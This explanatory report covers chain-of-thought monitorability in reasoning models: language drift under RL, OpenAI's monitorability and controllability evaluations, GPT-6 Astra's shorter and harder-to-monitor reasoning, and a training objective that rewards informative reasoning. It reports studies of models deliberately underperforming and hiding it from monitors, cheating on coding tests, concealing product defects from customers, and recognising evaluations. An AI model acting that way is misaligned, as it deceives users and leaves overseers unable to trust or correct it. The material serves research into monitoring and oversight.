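If strange text helps a model solve problems, RL will tend to reinforce it, and developers who suppress it will make the model perform worse. If it is only a leftover habit, they could remove it with little loss in performance. 1a3orn lists six possible causes, including these two, and notes that the effect of deleting the text depends on the cause. Deleting useful shorthand should reduce accuracy a great deal, while deleting a habit should reduce it slightly or not at all.

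Training can preserve a useless habit because the reward in this kind of RL applies to whole attempts. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, as R1-Zero did, and 4 are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's weight, whether or not it contributed to the answer.

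Now say the model has a habit of repeating a word. If the repetition occurs in 1 of the 4 correct attempts and 3 of the 12 wrong ones, the weights cancel out, and training neither encourages nor discourages it. But if the repetition tends to follow good reasoning, it might occur in 3 correct attempts and 3 wrong ones. Its total weight is then about +3.5, so it becomes more common even though it never helped. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues more broadly that many patterns in reasoning text are left over from earlier training, and that the model doesn't use them to reach its answer.

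Meta's report on its coding model CWM, quoted by a researcher commenting on 1a3orn's essay, provides some direct evidence of this process. It states that gibberish usually lowers the reward and so declines early in RL, but can increase later when some successful attempts happen to contain it. Meta saw this especially in software engineering tasks with agents.

Jose takes a position between the two explanations, arguing that the words have no meaning but that writing them gives the model extra passes through its layers, which it can use for useful computation. Removing the words would then reduce accuracy somewhat, even though a reader would learn nothing by studying them.

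1a3orn also considers it unlikely that o3 uses odd words to hide its reasoning. If it did, those words should be most common in tests of its alignment, where people are most likely to be checking. But "marinade" was slightly more common in the science puzzles.

Some of the shorthand in models' reasoning doesn't save tokens. *The unintelligibility is ours* examines DeepSeek V3.2, whose training penalised long reasoning. On logic puzzles about animals, the model wrote clipped sentences and shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs", although each full word is one token and each abbreviation is two. One abbreviated passage used 92 tokens but would have used 89 with the words written out. The model also confused two Chinese characters pronounced *dào*, a mistake people make when they type by sound. It seems to have been imitating hurried human notes, which are harder to read than finished prose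 but are still human language.

A researcher who studied o3 argues in the comments on that essay that most of the looping repetition came from safety training, which OpenAI applied after the main RL. Before that stage, the text had few loops, but familiar words had already taken on new meanings. A monitor would probably notice a word repeated ten times, but it could easily misread a fluent sentence in which a word's meaning has changed. Whether such changes help the model is still disputed.

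If more capable models needed a private language, their reasoning should be harder for others to use. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave weaker models the opening parts of 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models and recorded how often they could finish the problem. More accurate models scored lower on this test on average, but the correlation was weak (−0.39). GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model and had the second-lowest score, while Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and had the highest score. Skipping steps also lowers a model's score, even if its language is plain.

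### Drift as a distance from human writing

Sullivan and Koller tried to settle in general terms whether RL with verifiable rewards leads to language drift. They treat a model π as a rule that assigns a probability to every pair of a chain of thought z and an answer y, given a prompt x. P is the corresponding distribution for people. Nobody can compute P, but the proofs need only assume that it exists and gives every possible pair some probability, however small. They define a model's language drift as:

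LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)]

The sum over all pairs of z and y is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the model to people, measured in nats. It is zero if the model writes the same things as people with the same frequencies, and it grows when the model gives very low probability to something people write.

In their first theorem, an RL run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls. For any starting model and any task:

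sup LD(πₙ) = ∞

The symbol "sup" stands for the upper limit over all such runs, so drift has no ceiling. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always writes the least human chain of thought possible and then gives the best answer. Blending more and more of this model into the original never lowers the reward, because the reward depends only on the answer. Meanwhile, the probability of everything people normally write shrinks towards zero, and the drift grows without limit.

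The second theorem concerns supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the loss on the example outputs never rises. For any set of examples there is a finite number γ such that:

LD(πₙ) ≤ γ

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) limits how far a model's reasoning can drift from the example reasoning, because the loss covers the reasoning as well as the answer. A model that gave very low probability to the example reasoning would have a very high loss.

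The third theorem is the most ambitious. For any limit ε on drift, there is a looser limit δ > ε such that:

best reward with LD ≤ δ > best reward with LD ≤ ε

Allowing more drift always makes a higher reward possible. The best possible model would put all its probability on the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, so by this measure that model's drift is infinite. Any model with finite drift must fall short of it, and can improve by moving a little closer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing the frontier with this kind of training.

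### How a perfectly readable model can drift

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the measure covers answers as well as reasoning. The divergence splits exactly into two parts:

LD = drift in the reasoning z + drift in the answer y, given that reasoning

Consider a question on which people split evenly between answers A and B, where A is correct. Suppose a model writes the same English reasoning as people do, with the same frequencies, so the first part is zero. If it then answers A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time, its drift is:

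0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 1.6 nats

If the model becomes more confident and answers A 99.99% of the time, its drift rises to about 3.9 nats. Its expected reward also rises, from 0.99 to 0.9999, as the third theorem requires, but its reasoning text doesn't change.

The measure can also be low for a model that is mostly unreadable. A model that writes like people half the time and produces gibberish the other half gives each thing people write half its usual probability, so its drift is about ln 2, or 0.7 nats. If it produces gibberish 90% of the time, its drift is about ln 10, or 2.3 nats. The model that wrote perfect English and was 99.99% sure of its answer had more drift than either. A model that always wrote out the same flawless human solution would have infinite drift, because it would give every other human solution zero probability.

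In the proof of the third theorem, the best model can use any reasoning that ends with the right answer. It could use exactly the distribution of reasoning that people produce. So in this mathematical setting, a developer could prevent any drift in the reasoning and still reach the highest possible reward.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that all the drift in this theorem can come from the answers, but they argue that on very hard problems the reasoning must change too. If people mostly reason their way to a wrong answer, a model that copies their reasoning and then gives the right one must be using the words in a different sense. But the model could instead favour the rare correct solution, written in plain language, that an exceptional person might have found. This would count as drift, since most people don't write such solutions, but readers could still follow and check them.

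Real models may still face a trade-off between readability and performance. They can do only a limited amount of computation before writing each token, and developers want short outputs, so a compact private notation could help. The theorems leave out these limits because they assume a model can be any probability distribution. Measuring how much performance is lost by keeping reasoning readable therefore takes experiments, and DeepSeek's small loss on coding is more relevant than the third theorem.

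The ceiling for SFT may also offer little reassurance, because the γ in the proof can be enormous. It includes the largest ratio between the probability that people give to some text and the probability that the training examples give it. If people gave each token of a 256-token solution 10% more probability than the training examples did, the ratio for that solution would be 1.1 to the power of 256, or about 40 billion. SFT also doesn't protect readability if the examples are unreadable, as the synthetic traces in the chess replica were to most people.

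The first theorem bears on legibility because its proof changes the reasoning itself. It gives formal support to Korbak and colleagues' warning about outcome-based rewards, but it shows only that drift is possible. The training runs in the proof can jump to a completely different model in one step, while real RL usually starts from human-like text and moves in small steps, often with a penalty for straying from the starting model.

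### Familiar and novel tasks

Sullivan and Koller therefore ask when drift happens in practice. They expect little drift when RL only has to draw out what the base model can already do, and more when the model has to discover new behaviour. To test this, they trained three small base models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using RL and SFT, with five runs of each.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B already gave the right answer about 61% of the time, but it often went on to write another question and so received no reward. Much of what it had to learn was to stop after answering. The other two models could initially solve very few of the problems.

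The researchers measured legibility by adapting a method from Roytburg and colleagues. They cut each chain of thought off at ten points, hid the question, and asked three small chat models to guess which answer the text was leading to. They plotted the share of correct guesses at each point and took the area between the RL and SFT curves, which is negative when the RL model's text was harder to follow. In a second test, the guesses came from the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training. The gaps below compare checkpoints with similar accuracy, but the accuracies are for the best checkpoints.

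| Base model | Accuracy before training | After RL | After SFT | Gap, chat models as readers | Gap, sibling runs as readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. RL made the text harder to follow in the two models for which the task was new, and made almost no difference in Qwen. The models' answers also depended on the reasoning they wrote. When the researchers replaced a Llama RL model's reasoning with reasoning from another problem, the probability of its original answer fell by about 0.6 to 0.7.

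This is still weak evidence that novelty causes drift, because the familiar and novel cases involve different models, and Qwen may differ from Llama and Gemma in other ways that matter. A better test would train the same model on one task it knew and one it didn't. The SFT models also learned from GSM8K's worked solutions, which are short and explicit, so they set a high standard. The score also depends partly on the order of the steps, since a solution that leaves its main calculation to the end gives readers less information, whatever its language.

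The drift was slight. In one problem, grooming a dog costs $100 before a 30% discount. Llama's RL version wrote "The total cost of the dog is $100" before correctly giving the grooming cost as $70. That sentence mixes up the price of the dog and the price of the grooming, but it is still easy to follow. None of the published examples resembles the strings of odd words from o3.

Sullivan and Koller concluded from the sibling test that each RL run drifts in its own direction, because RL runs of Llama and Gemma were worse at following one another than SFT runs were. Such separate drift would be bad news for a developer hoping to use one model to monitor another with the same training, and it would fit the earlier finding that two RL runs change a model's weights in almost perpendicular directions. But the SFT runs all imitated the same solutions, so they would be expected to understand one another.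 For both Llama and Gemma, the gap between RL and SFT runs was also smaller when sibling runs were the readers than when outside chat models were, which might mean that the RL runs shared some of their drift. The two tests used different readers, so they can't settle the point. Having the SFT runs read the RL runs' text, and the reverse, would help to separate unclear writing from poor reading.

The experiments didn't test the third theorem. To test it in a way that bears on monitoring, researchers would have to reward a model for readable reasoning without limiting how confident its answers could become, then measure whether its accuracy fell on problems new to it.

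## OpenAI's reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Outsiders can't easily repeat the previous section's experiments on frontier models, because developers often hide the full reasoning. OpenAI has hidden its models' chains of thought from users since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that the company did this mainly to avoid pressure to supervise the reasoning. A model trained to write acceptable reasoning might learn to leave things out.

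Since December 2025, however, OpenAI has published several measurements of how well a monitor can read that reasoning. The early results were reassuring, but in September 2026 the company released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was clearly harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers disagree about the cause. In 2025, most of the worry was about reinforcement learning (RL), but better pretraining is now one of the main possible causes under discussion.

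### A score for monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations across 24 environments. In each one, a model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. Intervention tests change part of the task, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem, and the monitor identifies which route the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests.

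*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind these evaluations, combines two rates into a score called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is how often the monitor identifies cases that have the property, and the true negative rate is how often it clears cases that don't. Suppose a model cheats on 100 coding tasks and works honestly on another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags tasks by coin toss scores about 0.25. Plain accuracy would be a less strict measure, because a monitor that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate if the model cheated on only 2 tasks in 100.

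The score depends on both the monitor and the model being read, and OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same monitor.

In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with only the model's actions and final answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor. The clearest weak spot was Scruples, a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), where monitorability was very low.

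OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its frontier RL runs. It rose in the early steps and changed little after that. This was better than the 2025 warning had suggested, but two runs by one developer are weak evidence. OpenAI lists several ways RL could still reduce monitorability. Limits on length reward a model for reasoning less. A model may also learn to avoid lines of reasoning that tend to end in low-scoring answers, even if nobody grades the reasoning. Noise in training could also cause random drift.

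An independent study, *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), soon gave some support to the RL result. It tracked two small open models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and Qwen3-4B, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code, science and instruction following. Monitorability in one domain correlated strongly with monitorability in the others, which suggests a shared property, and RLVR strengthened that property. But the overall pattern was complex and depended on the training data, so a developer can't assume the next RL run will have the same benefit.

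The December study also gave an early sign that pretraining might affect how easy models are to monitor. OpenAI trained models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, then trained each on the same RL tasks. At equal capability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was generally easier to monitor than a larger model that reasoned briefly. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of the work can stay in its activations. A developer could choose the smaller model and accept higher running costs and slightly lower capability. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one of them didn't fit the trend.

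Asking the model about its work afterwards may take less compute. In preliminary tests, OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint. Reading the models' reasoning about these questions made monitoring more accurate, especially when the original reasoning was short, while reading only their replies helped less.

### Low controllability in early 2026

These tests didn't show whether a model could disguise its reasoning if it had a motive to. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* measured a related ability, CoT controllability, or how often a model can shape its chain of thought as instructed while still doing its task. The researchers built over 13,000 tasks by pairing problems from standard benchmarks with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase or avoid certain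 words. Obeying these instructions is harmless, but a model that can't obey them probably can't hide its reasoning from a monitor either.

The researchers tested 13 reasoning models, whose scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they had broken the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while longer reasoning and further training lowered the scores. In a version of the open model OLMo-3-7B, controllability fell by more than a factor of ten during RL training on mathematics.

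That fall makes sense if the reward depends only on the final answer, since training then doesn't reward a model for following instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI said it didn't yet know why controllability was so low, or whether it would stay low in more capable models. As an early warning, it began reporting controllability in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

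### GPT-6 Astra

The warning came six months later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the company's own measurements and the results of tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Three of them show how quickly the models changed:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
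| Controllability (UK institute) | – | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in mathematics (UK institute) | – | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

Long reasoning is harder to control, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths of reasoning to avoid favouring a model that writes little. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. The institute measured higher percentages for both models, but also found a large rise from Sol to Astra.

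OpenAI also repeated its ordinary monitorability tests, in which nothing encourages the model to hide anything, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol as the monitor. It scored the results using a filter that *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced to make intervention tests less sensitive to noise. When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also scored lower on Astra when it could read both reasoning and actions. It scored higher on Astra when it could read only actions, although OpenAI attributes part of that improvement to quirks in the tests.

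Most of the drop occurred because Astra's reasoning was shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty. For example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and 50% when it is short, whichever model wrote it. If Sol writes long reasoning 80% of the time and Astra 40%, the monitor catches 82% of Sol's misbehaviour and 66% of Astra's, even though the two are equally readable at any given length.

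The real results were close to this pattern in three environments, where the gap largely closed once OpenAI compared reasoning of similar, longer lengths. The gap remained in two others, where a change to the task had influenced Astra's answers but Astra justified them on other grounds in its reasoning. Making Astra reason for longer would therefore probably restore some but not all of the lost monitorability, and it would use more compute.

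Language drift seems to have played a smaller part. The institute found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than the two earlier models and uses more phrases with unclear meanings, though a reader can generally follow its reasoning. Preliminary evidence from the institute also suggests that the reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of a long task, when monitors of agents would most need to read it. Outside readers depend on summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyberattack tasks in the institute's tests.

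OpenAI then instructed the models to evade its monitors. In one test, it told them to answer questions about dangerous knowledge badly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A chain-of-thought monitor caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors and less than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which reads the full record, caught almost none from either model. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

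Other forms of misbehaviour were easier to catch. In a test of sabotage, a monitor that could see both reasoning and actions caught almost every case. OpenAI also gave Astra secret mathematics problems to solve during a coding task, each of which took it 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. A monitor looking for such problems detected them every time. OpenAI takes this as evidence that Astra can't conceal complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. If that is right, the greatest risk comes from tasks it can do without writing any reasoning, and the range of those tasks has grown.

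### Solving problems without written reasoning

The time horizon in the table measures no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing any reasoning. Researchers estimate how long each problem takes a person, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The institute used competition mathematics and required the answer in a single forward pass (one run through the model's layers). Astra's horizon of 30.9 minutes is almost nine times Sol's.

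The institute warns that contamination may have inflated the estimate. If a problem or its solution was in the training data, the model could recall the answer instead of working it out. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do a much wider range of tasks without reasoning than earlier models, including tasks where it had to answer immediately with a number and so could not reason elsewhere in the output.

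*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes an independent test with 37 benchmarks. Astra's accuracy was at least 98% on ten of them, while GPT-5.5 had reached the top of the scale on four. Because so many benchmarks were too easy, the usual method of fitting a curve to the results worked less well. The researchers could estimate the time horizon only roughly, at 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. Even 8 minutes is more than twice the institute's figure for Sol, though the two tests used different tasks.

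A horizon of half an hour indicates how much reasoning Astra could leave unwritten and still succeed, not how much it leaves out whenever it works. A model may write out its reasoning anyway, but a monitor then depends on the model's habits, which Korbak and colleagues considered a weaker basis for monitoring than a need to reason in writing.

### Recurrent depth

On the day OpenAI published the system card, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra's architecture uses recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Safety experts feared that this would cause people to lose the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning sooner.

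Their concern follows from the point made by Korbak and colleagues that an ordinary transformer has to write down intermediate results during a long calculation. Recurrent depth lets a model repeat some of its layers and so get further before it writes anything. If a model has L layers and runs a block of k of them r times, the number of consecutive layer steps per token is:

steps = L + (r − 1) · k

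An ordinary model with 60 layers takes 60 consecutive steps before it writes each token. If it runs its middle 20 layers four times, it takes 60 + 3 × 20 = 120 steps with the same number of weights.

For example, a prompt might list who reports to whom in a company and ask who is eight links up the chain from one employee. If each pass through a block of 20 layers can look up one link, the ordinary model, which has three such blocks, follows three links per token. It has to write down the third and sixth names before it can reach the eighth. The looped model follows six links per token and writes down only the sixth name, so a monitor sees one intermediate result instead of two.

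Writing out reasoning still gives a model far more room for calculation than a few loops do. An ordinary 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning has 60,000 layer steps, so a model with twice as many steps per token would still need to write out its reasoning on very long problems. Many more loops would reduce that need further. How much this matters in the long run depends on whether such designs spread, which is one of the questions in the UK institute's expert forecast.

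The unwritten results would still exist as activations, so a probe could in principle recover them. But a looped layer computes a new activation for each token on every pass, so a probe built for the first pass might not work on the fourth.

### The dispute over the cause

Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers had publicly argued that Astra reasons less in visible text. In the 2025 position paper, Pachocki and other researchers had asked developers to disclose such changes. OpenAI disclosed this one, but its explanation is still disputed.

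OpenAI mainly blames greater capability. Pachocki writes that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning, and that they are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning. OpenAI adds in the system card that the rise in controllability is correlated with the rise in capability without a chain of thought. This correlation only weakly supports the explanation, because much else changed between Sol and Astra and could have caused both increases.

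Critics point to Astra's reported use of recurrent depth. OpenAI is "quite confident" that no architectural change accounts for the rise in controllability, and its figures partly support this. Controllability had already risen more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, so a design reported only for Astra can't explain the whole trend. But recurrent depth should mainly affect what a model can do without a chain of thought, which OpenAI's statement doesn't cover. The best test would be to train two models on the same data with the same compute, one with recurrent depth and one without, but the system card reports no such comparison.

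Training might also have put pressure on the reasoning by accident. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not directly grade Astra's reasoning to any significant extent. It had previously disclosed that it accidentally graded the reasoning of several earlier models, though it found no clear loss of monitorability.

Indirect pressure on a model's reasoning is harder to rule out. Pachocki notes that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems, and that developers have to supervise many of those interactions. Korbak and colleagues had warned that training a model's visible output could also change its reasoning.

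The training data may have contributed too. Public text now includes much discussion of how laboratories monitor chains of thought, and a model trained on it could learn what monitors look for. Developers also train models on text written by other models, which may include reasoning that follows instructions closely.

The role of RL is harder to explain. In March, OpenAI reported that RL lowered controllability in a small open model. But in Astra, unlike in earlier models, it found that controllability rose especially during RL. The difference may come from the tasks. The small model's RL training covered only mathematics, while an agent in training may have to follow many instructions over a long task, which could also make it better at following instructions about its reasoning. OpenAI had not determined the cause when it released Astra.

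### What OpenAI's lifecycle study found

Two months later, OpenAI published a broader investigation, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined how pretraining, architecture, RL and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and controllability, two proxies for monitorability.

Pretraining affected how well models reasoned without a written chain of thought. Those whose base model had a lower pretraining loss did better. This agrees with the December study, in which larger models were harder to monitor than smaller ones of equal capability.

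Some architectural changes also improved reasoning without a chain of thought. This partly supports the critics, since it shows that a design choice can reduce how much a model needs to write. It doesn't contradict what OpenAI said in September, which was only about controllability, and it doesn't show how much of Astra's jump came from its loops.

RL could increase controllability. Together with the tenfold fall in the OLMo model, this suggests that the effect of RL depends on the run, so a developer would need to measure controllability during each one.

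Training on text generated by models could also increase controllability, so the training data plausibly explains part of Astra's controllability, though how much is unknown. If distillation passes controllability from teacher to student, it could spread to models whose developers never ran any RL.

Wang, Low and colleagues conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. They describe both proxies as imperfect, and their conclusion depends on how closely the proxies track monitorability in practice. A model that could solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write out every step, and one that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never try to mislead anyone. In Astra's case, however, monitorability did fall as both proxies rose.

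### Why better prediction means less written reasoning

Pretraining may be the hardest of the four factors for developers to address. They can choose not to loop a model's layers, but the purpose of pretraining is to lower the loss.

During pretraining, a model has to predict each token in one pass through its layers, without writing any reasoning first. Some tokens are hard to predict without a calculation that the text doesn't show. For example, a report may give a total without showing the addition, or a program may use a value that depends on several earlier lines. The loss falls if the model learns to do these calculations internally.

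Suppose that one token in every 100 is of this kind. A model that can only guess among ten equally likely values gives the right one a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30. A model that can usually work out the value gives it 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. If the two do equally well on the other 99 tokens, the average loss differs by:

(2.30 − 0.11) / 100 ≈ 0.022

The second model can then use the same ability on a task, and a monitor will have fewer written steps to read.

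A model can also lower its loss in ways that have little to do with reasoning, such as memorising facts or imitating an author's style, so the link needs evidence from real models. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) finds that a base model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of its successors. Models with lower loss also tend to be newer and to differ in other ways, so the correlation can't show how much of the improvement is due to pretraining. But it agrees with OpenAI's own study and has a plausible mechanism.

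If the link holds, recent progress in pretraining makes models harder to monitor. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models and proposed perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed these losses. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own codebase, which OpenAI had held out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

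In the example, the number of tokens per 100 that the model calculates instead of guessing rises by one a year at the earlier rate and by about seven a year at the new rate. The real gains surely have several sources, so the example shows only how much silent calculation a change of this size could represent.

The timing also fits OpenAI's monitorability results. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Much of that progress relied on written reasoning, which a monitor could read. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The measurements of December 2025 may therefore have been reassuring because models were then improving mainly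 by writing more. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. GPT-5.5 is a partial exception, because its controllability was still very low after pretraining had begun to improve.

The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. The same post reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Its author doubts this, but notes that OpenAI itself calls the amount of test data small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not correct for that. A tokenizer that produces fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well, so the change could have hidden some progress in the earlier period, but it couldn't have caused the steep fall since February 2026.

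The blog Don't Worry About the Vase calls the drop in loss from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 a huge leap, and OpenAI's figures include an unreleased model with an even lower loss. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, reports that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

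The UK institute sees a similar trend in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

OpenAI has said it will not accept a further loss of monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. The Astra system card doesn't specify the limit. OpenAI is also investigating monitors that read activations, which exist even when a model writes no reasoning.

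## Training objectives that reward readable reasoning or readable activations

In most cases so far, readability rose or fell as a side effect of training for something else. Developers can also reward readability directly alongside other goals, as DeepSeek did in a small way with its language-consistency reward. But training improves whatever the objective measures, and nobody has a formula for whether a person can understand a model. Most attempts have used small models or short training runs, except when OpenAI and Anthropic accidentally let graders see the reasoning of models they later released.

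### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Developers can encourage readable reasoning by having a monitor judge it and rewarding the model based on that judgment. But this can teach the model to satisfy the monitor without behaving any better, a risk that *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* discusses.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use a reward that needs no monitor and no labels. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt X, a chain of thought Z and an output O, it is:

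I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose a model writes a general solution to a coding problem half the time and hard-codes the answers to the visible tests the other half. Before anyone reads the reasoning, the uncertainty about which program the model will write is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reasoning always describes a general solution, even when the model hard-codes the answers, it removes none of this uncertainty and the mutual information is 0. If it always describes the program that follows, the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If it matches the program 90% of the time, 0.33 nats of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.37 nats.

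Real outputs have too many possibilities for an exact calculation, so the researchers estimate the quantity from several attempts at the same prompt. The reward for attempt i is:

reward = [ln π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − ln (average over k of π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))] / length of oᵢ

The first term uses the probability the model gives an output after the reasoning that led to it. The second uses the average probability of that output after the reasoning from each attempt in the group. Suppose there are two attempts, and the output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's. The average is 0.5, and the reward before dividing by length is ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. If the output is equally likely after either piece of reasoning, the reward is 0. The algorithm also caps the highest rewards in each group, so training concentrates on the least informative reasoning.

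This formula doesn't require the reasoning to make sense. A model could write "blue" before every hard-coded program and "green" before every general one, and still get the highest score. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model if the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning become more or less likely than in the starting model. "Blue" did not lead to hard-coded programs in the starting model, so the model is penalised for giving it that meaning. The penalty discourages new private codes but doesn't make them impossible, and it would not remove a code that the starting model already had.

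### Three models with degraded reasoning

The researchers tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. The first was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to give correct answers with less reasoning. A judge model scored its reasoning for completeness and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. On graduate-level science questions, its average score had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48. Training with the new objective recovered 56% of that drop and kept 80% of the savings in tokens. It recovered 42% of the drop on a broad set of exam questions and 24% on competition mathematics.

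These are small changes in reasoning that was still fairly readable. In another table, the recovered model scores 3.47, slightly below the compressed model's 3.48, presumably because the two figures come from different grading runs. The improvement is probably real, since three judge models compared the same sets of reasoning and each found a gain of 0.18 to 0.19 points. But simply rewarding longer reasoning was competitive, so this test gives little reason to reward mutual information instead.

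The other two models had learned to misbehave without revealing it. One was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that was trained under pressure from a monitor and cheated on most coding tasks. The other was a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects from customers. The last column of this table multiplies the rate of misbehaviour by the share of it that the monitor missed.

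| Model | Misbehaviour | Share the monitor caught | Misbehaviour missed, as a share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, before | 86.3% | 1.4% | 85% |
| Coding, after | 26.6% | 37.4% | 17% |
| Customer support, before | 55.6% | 39.5% | 34% |
| Customer support, after | 24.5% | 93.1% | 2% |

In the coding test, false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. The monitor's score on OpenAI's g-mean² metric rose from about 0.01 to 0.36, where random guessing scores 0.25. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain, because a model rewarded for length alone wrote about as much, and the monitor caught only 3.9% of its cheating. The monitor still missed most of the cheating that remained.

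Much of the improvement came from a change in behaviour. The share of coding attempts that truly solved the problem rose from 11.2% to 48.6%, mainly because the model now wrote the kind of reasoning that had already led to correct code before this training. Anwar and colleagues call this "replacement", and use "revelation" for cases where a model keeps its behaviour but describes it more openly. The objective favours neither, so a different model might disclose its cheating more openly but cheat just as often. That would still help a monitor, but developers can't count on this kind of training to make a model behave well.

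### Costs and wider effects

The objective caused no detectable loss of capability. When the researchers applied it to the original GPT-OSS-120B, accuracy changed from 50.4% to 49.6% on the science questions, from 78.6% to 79.0% on the exam questions and from 77.9% to 80.8% on competition mathematics. Differences of this size could be chance, since the science set has only 198 questions and the mathematics set only 60. By contrast, shortening the reasoning had reduced accuracy in mathematics to 58.8%, and the new objective then raised it to 64.2%.

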